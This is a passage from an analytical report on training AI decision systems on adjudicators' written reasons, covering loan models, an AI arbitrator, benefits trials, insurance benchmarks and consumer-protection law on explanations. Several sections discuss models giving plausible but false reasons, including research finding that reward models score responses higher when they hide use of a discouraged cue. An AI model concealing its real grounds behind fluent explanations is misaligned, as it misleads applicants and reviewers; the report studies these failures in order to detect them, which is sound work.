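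This method also has a loophole, because the model that writes the reasons still receives the whole file. It could write "debt payments too high" for a broker client whose debts are 30% of income, and the second model would refuse the loan. Requiring figures in the written reasons would let a simple program catch that falsehood. The program wouldn't catch a model that mentions a minor late payment only when the applicant used a broker, so the lender would still have to compare otherwise identical broker and direct applications.

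### Training on edited cases

The lender could supply the cases its archive lacks by copying files, switching the broker field and keeping the decision. Software can do this easily because the lender's rules give the broker no weight. But the lender has to know about the cue and correct any wrong refusals before copying them. Otherwise the model will learn to refuse direct applicants on the same bad grounds.

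Edited cases can also be used to train the model's explanations. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a second model reads an explanation and predicts how the first model will answer an edited question. Training favours explanations that lead to accurate predictions. *Position* (2026) suggests a related objective, in which the edits target the factors identified as decisive in the model's reasoning. In the loan example, the edit would lower the debt payments.

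Neither objective makes the decision lawful or fair. A model that refused broker clients and wrote "came through a broker" could score perfectly, so the lender would also need to train the decisions on edited files. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* notes that training methods of this kind require access to the model's weights. A lender that rents a model may not have that access. The paper's method instead limits which parts of the input can influence the decision while the model is in use. A lender could do something similar by deleting the broker field, though other fields might still reveal the broker.

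### Not rewarding explanations for sounding right

In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) trained a small language model on 30,000 mortgage applications with explanations written by GPT-5. They then rewarded it for matching the recorded decisions, and later for writing letters to applicants in simple, polite language. The politeness reward counts phrases such as "thank you" and "please". Neither the readability reward nor the politeness reward depends on whether the letter names the factors behind the decision.

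The model writes its explanation before deciding, so the reward for correct decisions has some influence on what the explanation says. But the model also sees the whole application when it decides, so its decision need not depend on the explanation. Three loan professionals and about 110 online raters generally preferred the trained model's explanations to the untrained model's. Their ratings measure plausibility, and a letter that gives an acceptable reason for a refusal actually based on the broker could score just as well.

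Rewarding a model for plausible explanations can encourage it to conceal how it reached its decisions. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) examined reward models, which score responses in place of human judges. The model giving the responses had a useful cue, but its instructions discouraged using it. Responses that didn't acknowledge using the cue got higher scores on average. In lending, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that an ungrounded explanation can be more persuasive than the correct one because it is fluent.

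Dropping these rewards saves money but may leave applicants with letters that are harder to read. A lender could settle the reasons first, have a model put them into plain language, and check that none has changed or disappeared. When a decision follows explicit rules, software can compute the reasons exactly. When Arunkumar gave three small models the complete list of reasons, their explanations included facts that could reverse the denial 95% of the time on average. A model that has learned its decisions from an archive has no such list, so the lender has to test the model to find its reasons.

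## Evidence from real cases and working systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from film reviews, medical records and invented loan applicants. A few organisations have built or tested systems on material much closer to adjudication, such as construction disputes, unemployment claims and disability decisions. Their accounts are better evidence on whether such systems are practical than on whether training on reasons helps, because none compares training on adjudicators' reasons with training on the outcomes of the same cases.

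### An AI arbitrator trained on past awards

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept the decision of a private arbitrator, who issues it as a written award. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers arbitrations, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. According to the association's announcement (AAA-ICDR, 2025), the developers trained the system on the association's own construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts.

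An award can be a full reasoned decision, so this is probably the nearest thing to a working system built on adjudicators' own reasoning. But neither the announcement nor AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator* (2025), a fact sheet, specifies what "trained on awards" means or what the experts labelled. The developers may have taught the model to write a whole award from the parties' submissions, or only to predict who wins and how much. The experts may have labelled correct outcomes, important passages or the quality of drafts. The fact sheet claims that the system reflects "real arbitrator logic", but a model that had only picked up arbitrators' phrasing might give the same impression.

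A case goes through four steps:

1. Both parties agree to use the system and submit their claims and evidence.
2. The system summarises the submissions, and the parties confirm that the summaries are accurate.
3. The system analyses the claims and evidence, applies the law and drafts an award.
4. A human arbitrator with special training reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final award.

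Suppose a subcontractor claims $40,000 in unpaid bills and the contractor replies that defective work cost $15,000 to repair. Both parties can check that the summary includes the two figures, but not how the draft treats the defects, because AAA-ICDR doesn't show them the draft. If the draft mistakenly awards the full $40,000, only the arbitrator can catch the error before the award is final. If the arbitrator corrects it to $25,000, the parties never learn that the system was wrong.

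It would therefore be useful to know what share of drafts arbitrators revise, but neither document reports this or the number of completed cases. The figure would also be hard to interpret, because a rate of 5% could mean that the drafts are excellent or that arbitrators accept them too readily. The association could tell which by having a second arbitrator decide some of the same files without a draft, or by planting errors in drafts for closed cases.

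AAA-ICDR reports that early testing of its AI arbitrator showed 20–25% faster resolution and costs at least 35% lower in documents-only construction disputes. Its fact sheet doesn't include how it measured these savings or what it compared the system with. Both parties have to opt in, and those who do may have simpler or less bitter disputes. For example, if ordinary cases take 100 days and AI cases take 78, but the AI cases would have taken only 85 with an ordinary arbitrator, the system has saved 7 days, not 22. The lower costs may not reflect less work either, since the association sets its own fees and could simply charge less.

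Even well-measured savings would be weak evidence for the value of training on awards. A general-purpose model without that training might draft just as quickly, and a faster decision is not necessarily a better one.

### A randomised trial in unemployment insurance

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, provide much stronger evidence about a different tool. They worked with Colorado's labour department, which decides who qualifies for unemployment benefits. When a worker and employer disagree, or a claim lacks detail, an adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. Many adjudicators kept their own questions in spreadsheets, then copied and edited them for each claim.

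The researchers trained one small language model to suggest topics for these questions and another, using 46,000 examples, to draft the questions. The archive held the claims and the adjudicators' questions but no instructions for what to ask, so the researchers used other models to write instructions that could have produced the old questions. They used only claims handled by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced, and had a larger model tidy the wording.

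The tool therefore learned from the questions skilled adjudicators asked, which are partial evidence of how they reason. An adjudicator who asks a worker "Did you report the unsafe staffing to your manager?" presumably thinks the answer matters under the rules, but the question alone doesn't show how the adjudicator would weigh the answer. Colorado's records also include written reasons for decisions, but the drafting model did not learn to write them.

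Eight adjudicators chosen by the department tested the tool on 200 old claims in which the worker had quit. Each worked on about ten claims a week, alternating weeks with and without the tool, and a random draw determined which came first. Each claim was assigned to four people, two with the tool and two without, which produced 788 drafts. Because each adjudicator worked under both conditions, the comparison didn't depend on whether better adjudicators happened to get the tool.

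Six quality-assurance staff and senior managers compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated which would be better to send to a real recipient on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. The researchers deliberately set no criteria so that the reviewers could apply their own. This avoids imposing an outsider's idea of quality, but it produces preferences without reasons, much like outcome labels. A developer improving the tool would have to guess whether a draft lost because it was too long or because it missed the main issue.

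| Questionnaires compared | Comparisons | Reviewers' preference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with tool, adjudicator alone | 750 | No clear preference | 0.37 |
| Adjudicator with tool, model alone | 202 | Adjudicator with tool | < 0.001 |
| Model alone, original questionnaire | 90 | Model, 54% to 31% | 0.1 |
| Adjudicator alone, original questionnaire | 105 | Adjudicator alone, 56% to 26% | 0.001 |

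The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance (p = 0.8). It increased the average number of questions from 3.8 to 4.3. Yet all eight adjudicators called it useful, and six said they would use it regularly.

The last two rows of the table show why the control group mattered. The original questionnaires are the ones adjudicators sent when the claims first came in. A study that compared only the model with these would probably have recommended the tool, although with 90 comparisons that result is uncertain. But adjudicators in the trial also beat the originals without help. Magesh and colleagues suggest that these adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, had no backlog to hurry them, or taken more care because they knew they were being watched. Any of these would have made the tool look more effective than it was in a simple before-and-after comparison.

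The one promising result came from two adjudicators who said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires these two wrote with the tool. Without it, their work had been worse than their colleagues'. The researchers infer that the tool may make weaker adjudicators more consistent with stronger ones. That is plausible for a model trained on experienced staff's questions, but the evidence comes from two people, and the researchers grouped them by an opinion they gave after using the tool.

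Adjudicators also improved the model's drafts by editing them, and sent only 22% unchanged. This is mildly reassuring about the AI arbitrator, though adjudicators may read more carefully in a trial than they would with a full caseload. The trial didn't follow the claims through to a decision, so it can't show whether better questions would have led to more accurate decisions.

### What agency records can support

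The Social Security Administration has spent about two decades turning its reasons for disability decisions into usable data. Staff who advised the Appeals Council, the agency's last level of appeal, used to describe possible errors in free prose. The Council replaced the prose with an electronic form that follows a decision tree with about 2,000 types of decision, according to Glaze and colleagues. The resulting data included the reasons the Council or a federal court had sent a case back to a judge.

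Such a reason is more informative than the label "reversed" because it identifies the step that went wrong. The agency used these records to find which errors were common in which offices and courts, and to train its judges. Closer reviews found that nearly all errors were inadvertent. They probably came from shortcuts that usually led to an acceptable result.

The records reveal few wrongful approvals, though, because claimants who win have no reason to appeal. The reasons also depend on who reviews the case. If one court sends cases back for poor treatment of medical opinions twice as often as another, the local judges it reviews may be making more mistakes, or the court may be stricter. A model trained on those reasons would learn some mixture of the two.

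The agency's most ambitious tool, Insight, checks draft decisions for about 30 possible quality problems but does not decide cases itself. For example, it can compare the age rule that a draft cites with the claimant's date of birth. Staff trained some checks on past decisions they had labelled, while other checks follow fixed rules. The repetitive templates used in decisions make poor rationales, but their standard order of findings made the decisions much easier for software to read.

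Internal studies associated Insight with better and faster work, but Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations have been limited. The first users were also volunteers, who may differ from their colleagues. The chapter's writers include Insight's creator and someone who helped run the office that developed it, both of whom had a stake in its success.

The same office built a model that predicted awards from basic case data, without using the reasons. It marked about 10% of cases as likely awards, while judges normally granted 2.5–3% in full. Even if it found every one of those, at least seven in ten of its predicted awards were wrong by that measure. The agency used the model only to move promising cases up the queue and did not show its predictions to adjudicators. A wrong prediction therefore made other claimants wait somewhat longer, but the same error rate would be intolerable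 in a system that decided claims.

Disagreement in past decisions also limits a model's measured accuracy. If six in ten judges would approve a particular claim and four in ten would refuse it, a model that sees only the claim can match a randomly chosen judge at most 60% of the time. More labels won't raise that limit. The judges' reasons might show whether they disagree about the claimant's health or about a regulation. Glaze and colleagues suggest using such findings to make human decisions more consistent before training a model to decide. Some archives would need many corrections. Magesh and colleagues cite a federal figure of 44% for incorrect denials of food assistance.

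### Insurance claims

Researchers have also tested models on claims with known answers. *InsClaimBench* (2026) contains 3,780 car, property and health insurance claims. Claims experts broke the policies and laws into small true-or-false rules, with formulas that combine the answers into a decision and an amount. Six general-purpose models then judged the rules, the claim and the payment:

| Model | Payout decision right | Decision and amount right | Individual rules right | Every rule in a claim right |
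|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.1% | 69.7% | 95.5% | 36.9% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 79.3% | 73.2% | 94.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77.5% | 69.2% | 87.1% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 76.6% | 64.9% | 91.9% | 26.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.2% | 64.3% | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.2% | 47.5% | 91.5% | 15.0% |

The last two columns are consistent with each other. A claim has about 23 rules on average, and a model that gets each one right 95.5% of the time, with independent errors, will get all 23 right in only about 35% of claims. A full reasoned decision is also hard to get entirely right, because each additional finding is another chance to be wrong.

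In 48% to 67% of claims, depending on the model, the payout decision was right but the model got at least one rule wrong. The models answered the questions about rules and payment separately, so this doesn't show that they gave unfaithful reasons. But an insurer that later used the rule answers to explain its payouts could easily send a correct decision with a false reason.

The researchers also changed facts in the claims, as a lender might to test whether a stated reason matters. In pairs of original and changed claims where a model had judged every changed rule correctly and calculated the original payment correctly, it still got the new payment wrong 9% to 19% of the time.

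Human experts did much better than the models on a sample of about a tenth of the claim families, getting 97% of decisions and 96% of amounts right. But the experts had the list of rules and the calculation rules, while the models made their payout decisions from the claim file without that list. This difference may explain some of the gap. A fairer comparison would give the models the rules too, or apply the experts' formulas to the models' own rule judgments.

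The claims are also synthetic. GPT-5.6-Sol generated the files, and each contains enough evidence to settle every rule, whereas real files have missing and contradictory documents. Using a DeepSeek model instead to generate the files changed decision accuracy by no more than 1.1 points, so the choice of generator seems to matter little. None of the six models tested had special training on these claims or on adjusters' reasons, so the results are a baseline that such training would have to beat.

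Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about two million real vehicle warranty claims. Each claim includes three short texts by a repair technician, describing the customer's complaint, the cause of the fault and the repair. The model reads the first two and writes the third. In about 80% of the cases tested, its answer was nearly identical to the recorded repair, and it did substantially better than general-purpose models without this training.

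This is good evidence that a fairly small model can learn an organisation's habits and vocabulary from an archive, but weak evidence about rationales. The technician's cause is a kind of written reason, but the model receives it as input and never has to produce it. Given the cause "compressor failed", the model can easily guess "replaced compressor". The model also recommends a repair without deciding whether the warranty covers it, and the recorded repair isn't always the right one. Mo and colleagues could test how much the reasons contribute by training the same model on complaints and corrections alone.

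### Whether an imitated justification gives the grounds

Pasquale and Malgieri (2024), in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, reject using past written reasons to generate justifications for decisions made on other grounds. They imagine an agency that scores disability claims by how closely their wording resembles that of successful claims. Because the score is too complicated to explain, the agency trains a chatbot on past decisions to write a justification. The text may look just like a judge's opinion, but it doesn't give the actual grounds for the decision, because the score had already settled it. A claimant who challenged the result would be arguing against reasons that played no part in it.

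Pasquale and Malgieri describe an opposing proposal by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who would accept machine-written opinions if they were indistinguishable from the work of competent human judges. His proposal has some force because appeal courts can't inspect a judge's thoughts, so they ask whether the stated reasons support the result. For decades, disability judges have also signed opinions that other people drafted, and a reason can be legally sound whoever wrote it. Pasquale and Malgieri answer that the law changes, so judges would have to keep repeating the test, which would use up some of the time saved.

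A more serious problem is that the chatbot has to defend whatever result it receives. Suppose a claimant can walk 300 feet with a walker, and the agency awards benefits at 100 points. Given a score of 105, the chatbot could write that someone who can barely cross a car park can't hold a job. Given a score of 95, it could write that the claimant is mobile enough for seated work. An agency could test for this by reversing the scores on a sample of claims and asking experienced judges to assess the opinions. If the judges found both versions convincing, the written reasons would offer no protection against a wrong score. If they found only the correct versions convincing, an unconvincing opinion would help reveal a wrong score.

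Volokh's standard is reasonable if someone has checked the opinion's reasoning against the result, but inadequate if the opinion was written to justify a result already chosen. The AI arbitrator's opinions could be of either kind. A human adopts its analysis as their own, which answers much of the objection if that person works through the file. But Pasquale and Malgieri also point out that drafting an opinion can make a judge reconsider, and a reviewer who starts from a finished draft loses some of that opportunity. In Liu's experiment with Chinese judges, writing reasons reduced the influence of irrelevant facts, which suggests that the loss could be real.

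The two scholars go further and argue that language models can't apply law to facts at all because they only predict words. This argument is less persuasive, since researchers can measure whether a model applies rules correctly, as *InsClaimBench* does. The objection about false grounds would remain even if the model scored perfectly.

They would still allow scoring for quick approvals, without written justification, as long as the agency never used it to refuse a plausible claim. Delay harms applicants. In one group of about 1.04 million disability applicants, 36% were approved at first and 59% eventually, so more than 200,000 people waited for benefits the agency later decided they should have. To reduce that delay, the agency would have to accept some mistaken approvals.

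### Comparing awards with outcomes alone

The arbitration association is well placed to test what written reasons add, because it has both the awards and the parties' submissions. It could adapt the experiment described earlier for a lender, training one model on the submissions and full awards, and a second on the same submissions with only the winner and the amount. A third model, without this training, would receive the contract and the relevant law, to show how much training on past cases helps.

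The savings in the fact sheet come from a package that includes new software, a simplified procedure and a human reviewer, so we can't use them to separate the effect of the reasons from that of past cases in general.

If one model were wrong in 20% of disputes and another in 15%, and each decided different disputes, the association would need to test each model on about 900 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same disputes for every model would usually reduce that number, because no model would get a harder set than another.

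## What consumer protection law requires firms to explain, record and test

Consumer protection law can require a firm that automates its decisions to give consumers reasons, keep records, or test the system. A firm can meet one of these duties while neglecting the others. For example, a lender could store every loan file for three years but never check whether its model refuses people because they used a broker.

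| Law | Reasons for the consumer | Records | Tests or assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B, on credit | Specific principal reasons for a refusal | 25 months for consumer credit | No general duty |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | The credit score used and its key factors | None attached to this notice | None |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | The decision and the system's role in it, with details left to state rules | Three years | None |
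| California privacy rules | An explanation of the system's logic, on request | Requests and assessments | Risk assessment |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | The procedure actually applied, on request | Proof of compliance | Impact assessment |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | An explanation of the credit assessment, on request | Procedures and information used | None specific to models |
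| EU AI Act | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | Technical documents and logs | Testing, from December 2027 |
| UK data protection law | Information about the decision | Proof of compliance | Impact assessment |

A risk or impact assessment is a written analysis of what could go wrong. It is weaker than a test because a firm can usually complete an assessment without running its model on any edited files.

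### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to know why a lender refused them credit, and Regulation B sets out how the lender must tell them. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or explain how to ask for them. Section 1002.9 of the regulation requires specific reasons, so "you did not meet our internal standards" and "your score was too low" are insufficient.

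The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored, which is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. A notice that lists the applicant's debts as a reason breaks this rule if they played no part in the refusal. The lender also can't omit a principal reason because it would puzzle the applicant. In the commentary's example, a lender must disclose the age of a car if it led to the refusal, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

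When a scoring model and a loan officer both assess an application, the reasons in the refusal notice must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the model refuses the loan, the notice must give the factors the model scored, not an officer's reasons. If the applicant passes the model's stage and an officer then refuses the loan, the notice must give the factors the officer reviewed.

The commentary allows more than one way to choose the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose a scoring system gives our applicant 10 points for debts and 5 for the application channel:

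| | Debts | Channel | Larger shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 10 | 5 | |
| Average of those who just passed | 25 | 12 | Debts (15 points against 7) |
| Average of all applicants | 20 | 18 | Channel (13 points against 10) |

Either method is acceptable, but they rank the two reasons differently, so a lender that gave only one reason could avoid mentioning the broker by choosing the method that ranks it second. The lender would do better to give both, which is within the limit of about four that the commentary suggests. Both methods also rely on each factor having its own points. A language model that reads the whole file doesn't score factors separately, so its developer needs another method that gives similar results.

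The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a second notice when the lender relies on a credit report. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report and, if it used a credit score, disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if recent credit inquiries are among them). These factors may not be the reasons the lender refused the loan. For example, an applicant's score might be low because of a missed payment, while the lender refused the loan because of the debt ratio. Under the commentary on Regulation B, the lender therefore can't list the key factors in place of its own reasons.

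Regulation B requires a lender to keep the application, any other information used to evaluate it, the notice and the specific reasons for the decision. The lender must keep these records for 25 months after the notice for consumer credit and generally 12 months for business credit. If a computer decides only from the data that staff enter, the lender may keep those data instead of the full written application. For the loan model, those data would include the broker field. An officer's note explaining the decision would usually belong in the file too, whether or not the lender trains a model on it.

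The regulation doesn't generally require a lender to test its system, but it encourages voluntary tests. If the lender corrects any likely violation, the results of a "self-test" are privileged, so regulators and applicants can't obtain them. Running the model on edited loan files might qualify, because it produces information that isn't in any real file. The lender must keep records of a self-test for 25 months and loses the privilege if it uses the results to defend itself.

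Age is an exception. A scoring system may use an applicant's age as a predictive factor only if its developer built and validated the system with accepted statistical methods, and the lender must have it revalidated periodically. These tests measure how well the system predicts, so a model could pass even if the reasons given for every refusal were false.

### The circulars and the 2026 amendment

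The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. The agency withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, but this did not repeal section 1002.9 or the commentary, which apply to both simple and complex systems. Lenders no longer have the circular as official guidance on complex algorithms, and they may be less likely to expect the agency to pursue violations.

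In another circular in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on a sample form when it wasn't the real one. The form's instructions already prohibit this, so the duty doesn't depend on the circular.

An amended Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026. The CFPB had proposed in November 2025 to remove liability for disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one group more than others without a sufficient business justification. It also proposed to narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and to restrict credit programs for disadvantaged groups. None of these proposals concerned the notice of reasons. But without disparate impact liability, people harmed by a broker field would have fewer ways to challenge it under federal credit law, and a truthful notice might be the first sign that the field affected the decision.

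### Which decisions Colorado covers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027 in lending, insurance, housing, employment, education, health care and public benefits. It does not list disputes between two businesses, such as the construction cases the AI arbitrator handles.

The law applies when an automated system "materially influences" a decision about a person. The system's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. According to *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the state's adopted rules allow for this even when a person reviews the output and makes the final decision. The law therefore probably applies when a loan officer reads a model's recommendation before refusing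 a loan.

Tools that only summarise or draft material for human review are exempt, which probably includes the question-drafting tool in the Colorado unemployment trial. The act may not apply to the state's labour department anyway. It lists public benefits, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law does not think the act applies to state and local governments.

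Insurance has a similar gap. The statute covers "claims adjudication" by name, then treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to a separate Colorado law on external consumer data and predictive models. Many refused insurance claims will therefore fall under that other law, which requires insurers to assess whether their data and models discriminate unfairly, for example by race. This comes closer to a testing duty than anything in Senate Bill 26-189, but it doesn't require insurers to check whether the reason stated in the letter refusing a claim was the real one.

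### What Colorado firms must tell people

After a refusal or other adverse outcome, the firm has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain the person's rights and how to request more information. That information includes the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used.

The statute doesn't expressly require the firm to give reasons for the decision, and it leaves the details of the disclosure to rules. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required accurate and specific principal reasons. The department issued a revised draft in October and adopted rules in November, so a firm should check the final wording before relying on the examples in the August draft.

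The August draft went further than Regulation B in several respects. A firm that relied on a risk score would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. If it relied on an inference, such as a prediction about future claims, it would have to identify the inference and its source. It would also have to name any factor that led to automatic refusal. The draft's example of a refused housing grant gives the program's income limit of $75,000, a kind of detail that reason codes usually omit. But the draft accepts "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough, so it doesn't always require firms to state the threshold.

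For a model trained on officers' notes, the draft's most important provision is that a firm would violate the disclosure requirement if it couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons for the system's influence. A lender could not comply by printing whatever note the model produced. The provision doesn't mention tests, and a simple set of written rules might not need any. But with a model trained on an archive of notes, it is hard to see how a lender could be confident of its reasons without testing them.

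In another of the draft's examples, a claims administrator's system refuses a home insurance claim because of the claimant's earlier claims and a prediction that they will make more. These would be strange grounds for refusing a valid claim. The draft warns that its examples don't imply that the grounds are lawful, so a firm can disclose its reasons properly even when they are bad.

A lender can combine the Colorado and federal notices. Under the August draft, the federal notice would also meet Colorado's requirement if the lender sent it within 30 days of the decision and added the information Colorado requires about the system and the applicant's rights. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules also cover decisions about existing accounts, such as sending a debt to collections.

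### Human review, records and developers' documents

The person can ask the firm to correct wrong personal data and to have someone reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, and must consider the relevant available evidence rather than simply default to the system's output. The reviewer needs enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output. An unfaithful explanation could therefore mislead the reviewer as well as the person who receives the letter. For example, if the explanation cites debts, the reviewer may check only the debts, even if another factor led to the decision.

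The firm has to offer human review only where it is "commercially reasonable", and the adopted rules set out when a firm may decline, according to PYMNTS. The right to correct data doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores, so an applicant could have a wrong income figure corrected but not the model's estimate of their risk.

Firms must keep records for at least three years after the decision, nearly a year longer than Regulation B requires. The records must show compliance, and may include the system's version and a log of changes. The statute doesn't require anyone to audit the records.

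Developers who supply a system to other firms must describe its intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of data used to train it. They must provide instructions for monitoring and human review, tell customers about important updates, and keep records for three years. A vendor could probably describe its training data as "past loan decisions and officers' notes" without revealing how many notes it used or whether anyone had checked them. The August draft recommended that developers provide, where appropriate, instructions for finding the main factors behind a particular output, which would help a lender more than such a general description of the data.

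A lender that trains a model only for its own use doesn't count as a developer, so it doesn't have to give anyone this description. It would still have to send the disclosures and keep records because it uses the system.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required risk-management programs and impact assessments and imposed a duty of reasonable care. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) lists these among the provisions the legislature dropped. The replacement law mainly covers disclosure, records and review.

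### How Colorado can enforce the law

Violating the act is a deceptive trade practice, and only the attorney general can enforce the act. The National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. If each false notice counted as one violation, 100 of them could cost a lender up to $2 million. The act does not give applicants a new right to sue, but they keep their rights under other laws, including discrimination laws.

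The attorney general must normally give the firm 60 days to fix any fixable problem before taking action. This requirement doesn't apply to knowing or repeated violations, and it expires in 2030. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time. With so little staff time, the department will probably depend on complaints to find false notices, and an applicant who receives a plausible reason has little cause to complain.

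The start of enforcement is also uncertain because xAI, an AI developer, is challenging the law in federal court. A court order of April 27 prevents the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's expected request to block the law, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to make that request, though Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that it may decide not to. The order does not change the statute or its starting date.

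Some businesses want a longer delay. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months after final publication in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The department had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted, but Crenshaw objected that this promise isn't binding and that the department hadn't defined the phrase. This is a fair complaint, especially for a lender that doesn't yet know whether its model's explanations are accurate.

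### The European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found the customer's finances too weak.

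The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computing step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that a firm might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender can get this information for the loan model by changing one field in the file and running the model again.

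The word "actually" rules out reasons that sound plausible but did not drive the decision, as the American commentary does. If the firm claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

A credit decision can fall under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions even if a human signs it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before a firm uses systematic automated evaluation to make decisions with serious effects, but it doesn't prescribe a particular test of the explanations.

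The revised Consumer Credit Directive applies from November 20, 2026, through each member state's own law. When a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's ability to repay, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance to respond, and a review of the decision. A lender that refuses credit must tell the consumer promptly and mention the automated processing and these rights. It must also document its assessment procedures and keep the information it used.

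Unlike section 1002.9, the directive doesn't require lenders to list the principal reasons in every refusal notice. Some applicants will never ask for an explanation, so a lender might find errors in its reasons less often. Those who do ask can talk to someone who has to review the decision, and that conversation may reveal more than four phrases on a form would.

The AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with some used for public benefits, life and health insurance, and dispute resolution. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on such a system can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and it doesn't replace the GDPR.

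The act also imposes the clearest testing duty of any law discussed here. Providers of high-risk systems must test them against measures and thresholds set in advance. They must also prepare technical documents, keep them for ten years, and build the systems to record events automatically. Firms that use the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems such as those used for credit scoring. It is less clear how far people can use the right to an explanation before then, because that right depends on the high-risk category.

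Even after the testing duty starts, the required tests won't necessarily detect the broker's influence. A provider has to test whether the system performs as intended and meets the act's requirements, but it could choose accuracy measures that reveal little about whether the explanations are true. A careful provider would also test the system on edited loan files.

### California and the United Kingdom

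California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply from January 1, 2027, to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Taft's *Reminder* (2026), another law firm's summary, firms must give notice before using such technology, and people have a right to opt out, with some exceptions, and a right to a plain-language explanation of the system's logic and how its output is used. Legal 500 notes that a separate duty to assess risks is already in force. Zweifel-Keegan warns in *A view from DC* (2026) that many systems may fall outside the rules because the underlying privacy law has limited scope. That law exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial privacy rules, so many loan applicants will have to rely on Regulation B instead.

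In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restrictions on significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but firms must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Data protection law also requires firms to demonstrate compliance and to assess the risks of high-risk processing. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty requires lenders to monitor the outcomes their retail customers receive. This monitoring could reveal an unusual refusal rate among broker clients, but the Duty doesn't require lenders to test each explanation.

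### Whether the law prescribes the training data

None of these laws requires a firm to train its model on rationales, and they generally don't require outcome labels either. Colorado requires vendors to describe the categories of training data but doesn't prescribe which to use. The EU's AI Act requires providers to use relevant and sufficiently representative data, with as few errors as possible, and to manage steps such as labelling. A provider could meet those standards with decisions alone, decisions with officers' notes, or repayment records.

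Regulation B comes closest to prescribing the training data, in its definition of a statistically sound scoring system. The developer must base such a system on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. This seems to require data on loan outcomes, such as repayment and default, so a model that only copies loan officers' refusals would probably not qualify. A lender could still use that model, but the regulation would treat it as a "judgmental" system and limit its use of age more tightly.

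Training on officers' notes therefore does not by itself satisfy the law. The notes may help a lender build a model whose reasons are easier to check, but the lender's notice must give the actual reasons for the new decision. The reasons recorded in past notes may also be false, as the evidence on officers' own explanations suggests, and it would be no defence that the model had copied them accurately.

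### The loan applicant's notice and file

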